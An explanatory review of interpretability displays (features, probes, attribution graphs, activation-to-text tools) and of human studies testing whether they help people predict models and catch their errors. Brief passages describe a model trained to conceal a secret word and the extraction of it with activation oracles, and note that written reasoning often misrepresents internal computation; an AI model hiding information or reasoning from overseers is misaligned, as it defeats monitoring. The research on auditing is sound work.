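# How interpretability tools that show internal computation affect human judgement of AI systems

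## What do these tools show, and how is a person's judgement of a model measured?

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how trained models arrive at their outputs. Some of its tools record what a neural network computes while it processes an input, and display part of that record as numbers, labels, diagrams or sentences. Researchers use these tools to debug models, to audit them for safety, and out of scientific curiosity. When they use them for debugging and auditing, they assume that someone who has seen the display will judge the model better than someone who has not. Experimenters can test this by asking people to predict what a model will do, or to pick out its mistakes, and comparing those who had the display with those who did not.

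### From input to output

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and converts each token into a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a series of layers, each of which uses weights fixed by training to compute new numbers for the next layer. In a transformer, the usual design for language models, each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between token positions, so the numbers at the end of a sentence can reflect a word near its start. The multi-layer perceptron then processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the numbers at the final position into a probability for every token it could output next. It outputs one token, adds it to the input, and repeats the process.

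The numbers a network computes as it processes an input are its activations. They are arranged in lists, and a single slot in a list is a neuron. Reading the neurons one by one seems the obvious way to understand a network, and it worked for small ones. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann et al., 2024), a survey of the field, describes how David Rumelhart and his co-authors inspected every activation and weight in their network in 1986 and labelled the rule that each one encoded.

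This approach fails on large models, only partly because of their size. Their neurons are typically "polysemantic", meaning that one neuron responds to several unrelated things. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) give the usual explanation in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study from the AI company Anthropic. A model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons. If one neuron responds both to legal citations and to pastry recipes, a reader who sees that its activation is 3.2 learns very little from that number alone.

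### What appears on the screen

The simplest display shows the raw activations, which are thousands of numbers for every token at every layer. Hardly anyone can use these numbers directly. Other displays replace them with something readable, but each replacement can introduce errors.

A common approach uses features, which are patterns in the activations that are each taken to stand for one concept. To show what a feature responds to, a tool lists the passages from a large collection of text where the feature is most active, usually with the relevant words highlighted. For an image model, it lists pictures. The reader then has to guess what the examples have in common. Often the tool instead shows a short label such as "flattery", which is a guess already made by a researcher or another language model.

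Most features of this kind now come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that researchers train to approximate activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. A feature's label can be wrong even where the approximation is good. The reader typically sees a ranked list of the features active at a chosen token, and the labels add up quickly across tokens. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built a set-up for an AI agent rather than a person, in which a single request could cover 32 token positions in a transcript and return the 15 most active features at each, for a total of up to 480 labels.

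A probe gives people much less to read, sometimes just a number or a coloured bar. It is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect only one property, such as whether the model is processing a true statement. Researchers have displayed these readings beside a chatbot's conversation window. Mueller and colleagues point out that a probe can instead detect another property that happens to accompany the intended one, and that many probing studies never checked whether the model used the information at all.

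Attribution graphs are more ambitious because they are meant to show steps. An attribution graph is a diagram of which features influenced which others as the model produced one output. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, the opening "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model completed it with "Austin". The graph showed a path from "Dallas" features to "Texas" features, which, together with "capital" features, led to features that promote the word "Austin". The model therefore appears to have taken two steps internally without writing either down. The graph also contained a more direct path to "Austin" alongside these steps.

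To build such a graph, researchers first train a stand-in for part of the model, with readable features in place of the perceptron's neurons. The stand-in for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features. They run it on one prompt and compute, for each pair of connected features, how strongly the earlier one contributed to the later one. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, where the method is set out in full, define the strength of an arrow from feature *s* to feature *t* as

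*A*(*s*→*t*) = *a*(*s*) × *w*(*s*→*t*),

where *a*(*s*) is the activation of the earlier feature and *w*(*s*→*t*) is the weight of the connection between them. The arrows that arrive at a feature add up to its total input, so in principle a reader can see exactly where that input came from.

In practice, a graph has far too many arrows to read, sometimes millions for a short prompt, so the researchers prune it. With their default settings, this removes about nine nodes in ten and loses about 20% of the behaviour that the graph explained. A pruned graph still often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows, and people grouped related nodes by hand to make the tidy diagrams in the published case studies. The graphs also don't show why attention moved information from one place to another. Lindsey and colleagues report that they got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the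 prompts they tried, so the Dallas example may not be typical. According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), anyone can now explore such graphs for several open models on a public website.

The newest displays are ordinary sentences written by activation-to-text tools, which are models trained to describe activations or answer questions about them. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) insert one model's activations into another model's prompt in place of dummy tokens, and add a question in plain English. One test model gave hints about a secret word that it had been trained never to say, as in the party game Taboo. The researchers inserted its activations into the second model's prompt and asked what the word was.

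Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, dispense with the question. They train two models as a pair. One turns an activation *h* into a passage of text, the other tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone, and training reduces the average squared error

‖*h* − *R*(*V*(*h*))‖²,

where *V* is the model that writes the text and *R* the model that rebuilds the activation. The idea is that a text from which one can recover the activation must contain much of what the activation encodes. When they applied the tool to a model in the middle of writing a rhyming couplet, at the end of a first line about grabbing a carrot, the text already mentioned a rabbit, the word on which the second line would end.

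The researchers acknowledge that nothing in that formula requires the text to be true or even readable. The descriptions sometimes make false claims about the input, for instance that a passage about a dynasty names a particular king when it does not. The researchers call this confabulation, and they deal with it by looking for themes that recur across neighbouring tokens and discounting single details. A person without that training might well give single details more weight than recurring themes, since a specific detail in a fluent sentence usually suggests that the writer knows something.

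### Reading, intervening, and accounts from outside

All of these displays show the model's computation without changing it. In an intervention, researchers change an activation during the run and observe the effect on the output. Lindsey and colleagues used interventions to check their graph. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the model output other state capitals. When they suppressed the "Texas" features and switched on "California" features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, it output "Sacramento". These results are much stronger evidence that the model used the intermediate step than the graph alone, because a feature can be active without affecting the answer.

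The difference between reading a model's internal computation and intervening on it also matters for experiments on judgement. A person who can intervene can test how the model reacts instead of predicting it, which is why Karvonen, Ong and colleagues restricted their AI agents to reading. If participants in a study can do both, an improvement in their answers could come from either.

Several other kinds of explanation look similar on a screen but are produced differently. Input heatmaps colour the words or pixels that mattered most for an output. LIME, a well-known heatmap method, fits a simple model to the network's behaviour around one input. Another, SHAP, divides a prediction among the input variables so that their shares add up to the whole. Some heatmap methods use the network's internals to calculate their scores, but they still show the reader only a map of the input, not the computation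 in between.

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text is also output. It can be informative, but Lindsey and colleagues note that it often misrepresents the model's internal reasoning. When a user asks a model why it gave an answer, the reply may also be a plausible story that an outside observer could have written. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, who train models to explain their own behaviour, use the word "self-explanation" without implying that the model has any special access to its internal state. Much of the research on people and explanations concerns heatmaps and written reasons, so its results may not hold for displays of activations.

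### Measuring judgement

The most direct test of whether somebody understands a model is simulation, in which the person sees an input and predicts the model's output. If the model is usually right, a person can score well by working out the right answer and assuming the model will give it too, so the informative cases are those the model gets wrong.

In counterfactual simulation, a person predicts how a model's output will change when its input changes. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues give an example from Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model from Google. A user asked it to explain a script containing a function with the parameters "max" and "min". The call randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but the model described the range as 2 to 9, and it misstated the range in 26 of 30 attempts. A person who understands the cause of the error can correctly predict whether the model would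 still make it if the parameters were named "a" and "b". With those names, the model made the mistake once in 30 attempts.

Error detection is closer to practical work. The person sees outputs and marks the wrong ones. Researchers need to count false alarms as well as the errors found, because a person who marked every output as wrong would catch every error.

Trust and reliance are easy to confuse. Trust is what people say about their confidence in a system, usually on a rating scale, while reliance is what they do, whether they accept its output or reject it. The two can come apart, as Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, note in their review of earlier work. Neither is good or bad in itself. What matters is whether people accept the right outputs, and two fractions capture this:

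- Over-reliance = wrong outputs accepted ÷ all wrong outputs
- Under-reliance = right outputs rejected ÷ all right outputs

An invented example shows why both are needed. A model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. People decide whether to accept each answer, first without a display and then with one.

| | Without display | With display |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 70) | 58 | 66 |
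| Wrong answers accepted (of 30) | 12 | 22 |
| Answers accepted in all | 70 | 88 |
| Correct judgements (of 100) | 76 | 74 |
| Over-reliance | 40% | 73% |
| Under-reliance | 17% | 6% |

A judgement is correct if the person accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one. Without the display, the person accepts 58 right answers and rejects 18 wrong ones, for a total of 76 correct judgements. With the display, they accept 66 right answers and reject 8 wrong ones, for a total of 74. Overall acceptance rises from 70 answers to 88, while judgement gets slightly worse. A study that reported only acceptance, or only a trust rating that rose with it, could present this as a success.

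With the display, people accepted 18 more answers, of which 8 were right and 10 were wrong. If they had picked 18 at random from the 30 they had previously rejected, they would on average have accepted about 7 right answers and 11 wrong ones. So the display made people more willing to accept answers but hardly helped them tell good answers from bad. Whether the loss of two correct judgements is serious depends on the setting. If accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one, as it might in medicine, the rise in over-reliance from 40% to 73% is the main concern.

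### Compared with what?

The meaning of a claim that a display helps depends on what the comparison group had. The simplest comparison is with people who have no tool at all. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (Mohseni et al., 2018) found that most studies used this baseline. Its weakness is that a display can affect people in ways other than by informing them. They may spend longer on the task, or feel reassured because an explanation is there. An old experiment in social psychology found that people were more willing to grant a request that came with a justification, even an empty one.

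Some researchers therefore give the comparison group a placebo, a display of the same form without useful content. Shymanski, Brue and Sen did this in *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) with 189 people who had to choose the best age to claim US Social Security benefits. After each of ten practice cases, one group got a real explanation of the correct answer, for example that a person with a long life ahead should file later to increase the monthly payments. Another group got an empty explanation, such as that filing at 70 brings the most benefit in the long run, and the rest got none. Everybody then did ten test cases without help.

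On the test, the average error was 2.52 years after real explanations, 3.05 after empty ones and 2.87 after none. The two groups that received explanations were equally satisfied with the software agent that gave them, so a satisfaction survey alone would have missed the difference. The result also depends on the baseline, because real explanations led to clearly lower error than empty ones, but their advantage over no explanation fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.07). People given real explanations did earn larger bonuses for accuracy than both other groups. The explanations concerned a benefits calculator, not a neural network, so the study is useful mainly as an example of how to design such experiments.

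Lukassen and colleagues also show how the apparent effect of an explanation can depend on the baseline, with the large caveat that their "readers" were two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. The models judged how far a forecast of household electricity use had missed. They were right 35.8% of the time with only the forecast and its input data, 39.2% with a fluent written explanation and the figures on which it was based, and 41.7% with the same figures but no explanation. The explanation appears to help against the first baseline and hurt against the last, but none of these differences is statistically reliable. In a separate placebo test, the presence of text raised the models' confidence regardless of its content.

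An even harder comparison for displays of internal computation is with more examples of the model's behaviour. Somebody who spends ten minutes with an attribution graph could have spent them trying the model on twenty similar questions. If that works as well, the graph has added nothing they couldn't have learned more easily from the model's outputs. The activation oracles of Karvonen, Chua and colleagues show how much the choice of comparison can matter. They outperformed every earlier tool that reads internals on three tests of extracting a secret from a model. But they matched or beat the best method that uses only outputs, which was to let the model continue a sentence such as "The secret is", on only two of the three.

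### How often anyone checks

Tests with people are rare in this field, though it is hard to say how rare. The best-known figure comes from *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025), a study from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US research centre. The team worked with a librarian to find 18,254 papers on explainable AI in the Scopus database. A narrower search for terms that suggest human testing left 253. The team read these, excluded 16 as off topic, and found that 128, or 0.7% of the 18,254, reported some form of human evaluation. A news article from the laboratory gives the count as 126 and quotes Suh as having expected 30 or 40%.

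The 0.7% is better read as a lower bound. Nobody on the team read the other 18,001 papers, and the narrower search checked only titles and abstracts for phrases such as "user evaluation" or "human feedback". The list did not include the word "study", so the search would have missed an abstract that mentioned a "user study" but none of the listed phrases. Suh and colleagues write that even if their search missed nine in ten of the human tests, the share would be only 7%. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, got a much higher share from a different sample. They used a language model to review 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024, and 11% included user studies.

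The quality of the tests is also a problem. Of the 128 papers, 13 did not report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. Many asked participants little more than whether they found the explanation explainable, which at best measures satisfaction. *Position: Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies* (Pičulin, Petek and colleagues, 2025) examined 607 explainable-AI papers with user studies, nearly five times as many as the Lincoln Laboratory team found. The widespread faults it reports include having no baseline comparison and no placebo explanations.

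## Can people work out what an internal feature responds to?

A display of features helps only if the reader can tell what each feature responds to. Someone who thinks a feature responds to dogs when it responds to fur will misread the display. Researchers have studied this ability most carefully in image models, where they can show people pictures and ask them to match, point or describe.

The early experiments used convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image and record how strongly each filter responds at each position. The experimenters averaged one filter's response over the whole image and treated the result as the activation of a "unit". A unit roughly corresponds to a neuron in a language model and, like a neuron, can respond to several unrelated things.

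### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, designed the test that later studies adapted. In a typical trial, one side of the screen shows nine images that strongly activate a unit, and the other shows nine that activate it least. Two new photographs appear in the middle, one of which also activates the unit strongly. The participant has to pick that one, clicking a number from 1 to 3 to show how confident they are, and then learns whether they were right. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

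The researchers evaluated a popular display called a feature visualization, a synthetic image that an algorithm makes by starting from random noise and repeatedly changing the pixels to increase the unit's activation. They compared it with the photographs that activated the unit most strongly in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures.

Ten participants chose correctly 82% of the time with the synthetic images and 92% of the time with the photographs, which were included only as a simple baseline. Without reference images, they scored close to chance. When they were right, they answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs than with synthetic images and were more often very confident. In a second experiment with 23 people, those who already knew about convolutional networks did no better than those who did not.

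These scores are close to an upper limit because the researchers made the task as easy as possible by taking the two middle photographs from the extremes of the unit's range.

Feature visualizations might still have an advantage on the harder question of which part of an image activates a unit. Photographs of dogs usually contain both eyes and whole faces, so they can't easily show which of the two activates the unit. A synthetic image should contain only what drives the activation. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, using a form of counterfactual simulation. Participants saw nine reference images and two copies of a new photograph, each copy with a square patch covering a different part. The researchers had placed one patch where it reduced the unit's activation most and the other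 where it reduced it least. Participants had to say which copy would still activate the unit more.

The experiment had five conditions, with 50 crowdworkers in each. People who saw feature visualizations, which are synthetic images, were right 68% of the time according to the paper's abstract, or 67% according to its results section. People who saw no reference images were right 60% of the time. Three simpler displays worked as well as the synthetic images, at 66 to 67%: photographs, a mixture of photographs and synthetic images, and photographs blurred everywhere except at the important patch. Two of the researchers also took the test and did only slightly better, scoring 69% with synthetic images and 73% with photographs.

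Most of the correct answers here had little to do with the unit. People who saw only the two test images, without references, were right 60% of the time. A rule that always picks the copy in which the main object is more visible, whatever the unit, was right 63% of the time. Accuracy with the displays was therefore seven or eight percentage points higher than with the test images alone, and only four or five points higher than with that rule.

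Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, then ran the two-photograph test on nine models. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses, of which about 76,000 passed the quality checks. With photographs as references, people chose correctly around 80% of the time for all nine models. None was easier to understand than GoogLeNet, the old network Borowski and colleagues had used, even though the largest had 13 times as many parameters and some were trained on 400 million images instead of about one million.

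The 80% accuracy also depended heavily on extreme examples. For two of the models, the researchers repeated the test with middle photographs from slightly inside the extremes, such as the 99th percentile of a unit's activations. A picture at that level still activates the unit more than 99% of others do, but accuracy fell sharply when the references were photographs and came close to chance when they were synthetic images. Units that had been easy at the extremes did not necessarily stay easy. People had apparently learned to recognise the pictures that activate a unit most without learning much about how it responds to others.

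### Right answers from uninformative pictures

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) exposed a further weakness of the two-photograph test with a control experiment in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*. They kept the weakly activating reference images but replaced the strongly activating ones with pictures from the middle of the unit's range, ranked 25,000th out of 50,000. These pictures reveal almost nothing about what the unit responds to, so participants should have scored 50%.

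Participants scored significantly above chance on units from both models. The 62 participants tested on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, scored 60.0%, and the 46 tested on ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, scored 53.6%. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens.

The likely explanation is that participants chose by elimination. Suppose the weakly activating images show corn, and one of the two photographs in the middle also shows corn. A participant can infer that the other photograph is the answer without knowing what the unit responds to. Elimination evidently worked better for ResNet-50 than for ViT-B/32, so the same raw score doesn't indicate the same level of understanding for both models.

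The 2023 comparison by Zimmermann and colleagues put ResNet-50 ahead of ViT-B/32, with 83% against 80%. Colin and colleagues reversed this ranking by measuring each model from its own baseline. ViT-B/32 was 27 percentage points above its baseline, compared with 23 for ResNet-50.

Subtraction is only one way to make the correction, however. A model with a high baseline has less room to rise above it. One could instead assume that people who understand a unit always answer correctly, and that everyone else falls back on elimination. The share of cases in which people understood the unit would then be

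(score − baseline) ÷ (100% − baseline),

which gives 57.5% for ResNet-50 and 56.9% for ViT-B/32. On that assumption the two models are practically tied. With either correction, the original three-point lead is no evidence that ResNet-50 was easier to understand.

Elimination may also have raised scores in the 2020 experiment, which used the same layout. The condition without reference images could not have revealed this, because it removed the weakly activating images along with the strongly activating ones. The advantage of photographs over synthetic images seems less likely to depend on elimination. When Borowski and colleagues showed only one strongly activating image, so that people could not answer by elimination, people still scored higher with a photograph (73%) than with a synthetic image (64%).

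### Pointing at a feature and naming it

Colin and colleagues replaced the old test with two tasks that have no wrong option to rule out. They also replaced units with features from sparse autoencoders, hoping each feature would stand for a single thing. For each of 559 ImageNet pictures, they tested the three features that contributed most to a classifier's decision.

In both tasks, participants see one synthetic visualization of a feature, nine photographs that strongly activate it, and nine heatmaps showing where it fires in those photographs. In the first task, they then click where they expect the feature to fire in a new photograph. In the second, they describe the feature in a short sentence and rate their confidence from 1 to 5.

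Scoring the clicks takes some care, because some features fire on one small spot and others across half the picture. The researchers compute a heatmap for the new photograph and use two numbers from it. Let *p* be the share of pixels that are no hotter than the clicked one, and *m* the share that are no hotter than the average for the picture. The score is

*s* = 0.5 × *p*/*m* if *p* is below *m*, and

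*s* = 0.5 + 0.5 × (*p* − *m*)/(1 − *m*) otherwise.

Suppose a feature fires on a small spot, so that 70% of the pixels are below average heat (*m* = 0.70). A click on a pixel hotter than 94% of the picture scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.24/0.30 = 0.90. A click on a pixel hotter than 35% of the picture scores 0.25.

The researchers treat 0.5 as chance, but strictly it is the score for clicking on a spot of average heat. In this example, clicks scattered evenly over the picture would average 0.40. People also tend to click on the main object, and the 2021 occlusion test showed how well they can do by relying on that habit. The instructions warned participants that the feature might have nothing to do with the main object, but no comparison group clicked without seeing the display. The scores are therefore better for comparing models than for measuring how much people learned from the display.

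The descriptions get two scores, plausibility and agreement. A separate model that compares text with images measures plausibility, which is how well a description matches the parts of the photographs where the feature fires. A description paired with the wrong feature has a plausibility score of about 0.19. Agreement is how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature are.

About 440 people took part, and the analysis covers 13,400 responses from the 377 who passed the checks. All six models were vision transformers. Two were trained the traditional way, on labelled images. The other four were foundation models, which have general-purpose training. DINOv2 and DINOv3 were trained on images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP on images with text. The table gives typical scores, with the click score multiplied by 100.

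| Model | Learned from | Click score | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (smaller) | labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | labels | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | images | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | images | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | images and text | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | images and text | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

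All four foundation models scored below ViT-B, the traditional model of the same size, on clicking, plausibility and agreement. Colin and colleagues conclude that foundation models are generally harder for people to interpret. They also found no significant link between how interpretable a model's features were and how well it classified or segmented images.

The evidence that DINOv2 and SigLIP are harder to interpret than the traditional models is fairly good, but CLIP and DINOv3 may be close to the traditional models. The heatmaps used as correct answers are themselves estimates, and the researchers rescored the same clicks with a second heatmap method. ViT-B fell to 73.8, only just ahead of DINOv3 at 72.4 and CLIP at 72.2, while ViT-S fell below both, to 69.2. DINOv2 and SigLIP remained at the bottom, with 64.9 and 57.8.

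It is also unclear why some models do better. Models whose features fire on small, confined areas scored higher on both tasks (the correlation with the click score was 0.91), perhaps because a small area gives people something definite to point at and name. But this is a correlation across only six models, and in 2023 Zimmermann and colleagues found no reliable relationship between how concentrated an individual unit's activation was and how easily people understood it. The two studies used different tasks and different kinds of feature, so their results don't strictly contradict each other.

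### Confidence without accuracy

Participants were more confident about DINOv2's features than about those of the other five models, with an average rating of 3.68 out of 5. But they were least accurate at locating DINOv2's features by clicking and agreed with one another least about them, and DINOv2 ranked second to last on plausibility.

People's average confidence was highest for DINOv2, but only 0.07 points higher than for ViT-B, so the exact order deserves little weight. Average confidence stayed between 3.38 and 3.68 for all six models, while click scores ranged from 71 to 86, so people hardly seemed to notice when a model's features were harder to understand. Confidence rose somewhat with the quality of the descriptions, but the correlations were weak, at 0.34 with plausibility and 0.30 with agreement.

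In the 2020 experiment, by contrast, people were more confident and more accurate with photographs than with synthetic images. Confidence ratings can therefore give some indication of which display is better, but the DINOv2 result shows that they can fail badly when researchers use them to compare models. This is possibly because nine similar photographs nearly always suggest some name. If they all show birds on branches, people think of "bird" at once, and they can't see from the display that the feature actually responds to the branches.

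Colin and colleagues suggest some caution about DINOv2's reputation among researchers for having features that are easy to interpret. Researchers who judge a model's features by looking through examples and asking whether they make sense are relying on the same feeling of understanding that misled these participants.

The same problem affects studies that collect only ratings. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) built an image classifier that makes its decisions through sparse-autoencoder features, and showed 38 volunteers the images that most activated each feature, sometimes with heatmaps. Volunteers rated the features as more interpretable with heatmaps, especially features from early layers, which tend to be simple visual patterns. The average gain for early-layer features was about half a point on a five-point scale, but the gain was three points for one feature that seemed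 to respond to backgrounds.

Heatmaps may well have helped, since it is hard to recognise a background as what ten photographs have in common unless something marks it. But nobody tested whether the volunteers could correctly say what the feature was. The published comparison also focuses on features that had scored 2.5 or less without heatmaps. Features selected for low ratings tend to get higher ones from a second group of people even without heatmaps, so part of the gain could be chance.

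### From one feature to the whole model

People who correctly name what a feature responds to may still be unable to predict when it will fire. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) reports a small survey on two sparse-autoencoder features from a model processing bird photographs. One feature responded to tree branches and the other to water. Participants saw five photographs, each divided into 16 squares with the feature's activation marked as low, medium or high. They described what the feature responded to, then marked the activation they expected in each square of ten new photographs.

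Most people named "branches" and "water" correctly, but filling in the squares was harder. The correlation between their answers and the true activations averaged 0.51 for branches and 0.63 for water, where 1 would be perfect. A language model doing the same task from written captions of the squares reached 0.66 and 0.88. The researchers recruited 21 people but dropped five whose descriptions were missing or too vague, so the human averages are, if anything, too high. The survey shows that predicting a feature's activations can be harder than naming it, even when the feature is unusually easy to name. It covered only two such features, so it can't show how large the gap usually is.

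Common ways of checking labels miss gaps between a label and what the neuron responds to. According to *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), perhaps the most common method is to show people the inputs that activate a neuron most and ask whether the label fits them. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, point out that this leaves out weaker activations and inputs that fit the label but don't activate the neuron. Suppose a neuron responds only to dogs and somebody labels it "animal". The pictures that activate it most all show animals, so the label passes, but anyone who relies on it will wrongly expect the neuron to activate for cats.

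The researchers propose comparing the label with the neuron's activations over a whole collection of images instead. This needs far more human judgements, some of which will be wrong. In their tests with clear concepts such as "lizard", crowdworkers gave the wrong answer about 13% of the time when asked whether a picture showed the concept.

Language models have the same problem, which can come from the feature itself as well as from its label. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, took passages that activated a feature in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. They had another language model write ten new passages with the same kind of content, and checked how many of them also activated the feature. Of 1,347 features that looked clear according to a standard automatic score, most activated on more than half of the new passages, but 82 activated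 on half or fewer, including 23 that activated on a fifth or fewer.

To check whether the new passages were simply poor imitations, the researchers showed human judges a mix of passages that had activated a feature and passages that had failed to, without saying which was which. The judges rated 79% of the failures and 83% of the successes as indistinguishable from the feature's known examples. So a person who had read those examples carefully would have wrongly expected the feature to fire on most of the failures.

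Only about 6% of the clear-looking features were this unreliable, though the analysis had already excluded most of the features in the dictionary, including rare ones. The usual display doesn't show which features are unreliable. If a feature labelled "harmful request" is active, that is some evidence that the model has detected such a request, but a reader can't safely conclude from an inactive feature that the model hasn't detected one.

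Predicting a model's output takes more than recognising individual features. An image classifier combines many features, so a person who correctly names the three most important ones in a picture may still not know which class the model will choose. The features also leave out some of the computation. For ViT-B, which had the highest click score in the 2026 study, the sparse autoencoder accounted for about 72% of the variation in the activations, and no display of its features could show the rest. None of the participants in these experiments had to predict a model's output or find a fault in it.

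## Does seeing how a model reaches an answer help people predict it and catch its mistakes?

No screen can show the whole computation of a neural network, so when a display fails to help, the reason may be something it left out. A short formula avoids this problem. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people on a model small enough to show in full. It predicted the prices of apartments in New York:

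predicted price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000.

### Apartment prices with the formula visible

The first experiment randomly split 1,250 crowdworkers into five groups of about 250. Two groups could see the model's coefficients, the dollar amounts by which it multiplied each input. Two others used a "black box" model, which showed its predictions but not its coefficients. In each pair, one group had the two-input model described above and the other had a model with eight inputs. The fifth group had no model. The researchers chose ordinary apartments for which both models gave the same prediction to the nearest $100,000, so only the presentation differed.

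Participants who were given a model first saw its predictions and the real prices for ten practice apartments. The black-box groups had therefore already seen examples of the model's behaviour, which makes them a fairly demanding comparison. For each new apartment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. The table shows the average results for ten ordinary apartments, which had a mean sale price of about $1.2 million.

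| What people saw | Error in guessing the model's prediction | Gap between own estimate and the model's | Error of own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two inputs, coefficients visible | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Eight inputs, coefficients visible | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Two inputs, black box | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight inputs, black box | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
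| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

People guessed a model's predictions with 36% less error when they could see its two coefficients than when the same model was a black box. But people who saw a model with eight coefficients guessed worst of all the groups. *Rules or Weights?* (2026), a study of how people simulate simple models, offers a possible reason. Some of its 24 participants used the displayed weights to calculate approximate answers, which is easy with two inputs and tedious with eight.

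Better simulation did not lead people to follow the model more closely. The group with two visible coefficients stayed about as far from its predictions as the group with the eight-input black box (*p* = 0.5). They should have followed it more, because the model was more accurate than any group. Its average error was about $178,000 in the apartment data that Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues published with an earlier version of the paper, well below that of any group. People with two visible coefficients reported more confidence in the model than people with the eight-input black box, but only by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale (a standardised effect, Cohen's *d*, of 0.23).

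The last two apartments tested whether people could correct large mistakes. One was an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The formula adds $350,000 for every bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it overpriced this apartment at about $1.5 million. People who could see coefficients stayed closer to this price than people with a black box (*p* = 0.003). The group with two visible coefficients gave an average estimate of $1.48 million, while the other three groups with a model averaged between $1.25 million and $1.38 million.

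The other was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. It had sold for $649,000, but the two-input model predicted $1.19 million. People who could see the model's coefficients estimated the price less accurately than people shown a black box, and people without any model were the most accurate.

A repeat of the experiment with 750 new participants, and prices divided by ten to resemble those elsewhere in the United States, gave similar results. People again predicted the model's output best when it had two visible coefficients, with an average error of $12,000 against $20,000 to $26,000 in the other groups. Visible coefficients again made people worse at correcting the price of the three-bathroom apartment. But the difference in stated confidence shrank to almost nothing (*d* = 0.07).

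### Information overload

The researchers had expected visible coefficients to help people catch these errors. The coefficients showed that the two-input model added $350,000 per bathroom and did not use the number of bedrooms.

The researchers' main explanation is information overload. With more numbers to look at, people pay less attention to the apartment itself and don't notice that it is odd. The researchers also suspected anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. Participants estimated the price themselves while their guess at the model's prediction was still visible. Those who could see the two-input formula had guessed its inflated price more accurately, so they had a higher number in front of them. Those with a black box had apparently assumed that the model would allow for the strange layout, and had guessed lower.

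A third experiment, with 1,000 people, changed the order of events. Participants estimated all twelve prices before they met the model, then revised their estimates once they had seen its predictions. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the model:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |model's prediction − first estimate|.

A value of 1 means that the person adopted the model's prediction, and 0.5 means that they moved halfway towards it. This measure also showed no significant difference between the two-input model with visible coefficients and the eight-input black box. But the harm to error correction disappeared. This fits both explanations, because participants had already looked at each apartment without distraction, and the number in front of them was now their own first estimate.

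In the fourth experiment, the researchers tried to separate the two. They removed the step in which people guessed the model's prediction, and used only the two-input model. For half of the 800 participants, they put a message in red above the odd apartments, pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and asking people to take it into account.

Without the message, the average estimate for the three-bathroom apartment was $1.43 million with visible coefficients and $1.32 million with a black box. With the message, it was $1.27 million in both groups. The researchers also invented a more unusual apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, which the model priced at about $1.1 million. Without the message, estimates for this apartment averaged $1.03 million with visible coefficients and $0.92 million with a black box. With the message, the averages fell to between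 $0.84 million and $0.89 million, and the difference between the two displays was no longer significant (*p* = 0.10).

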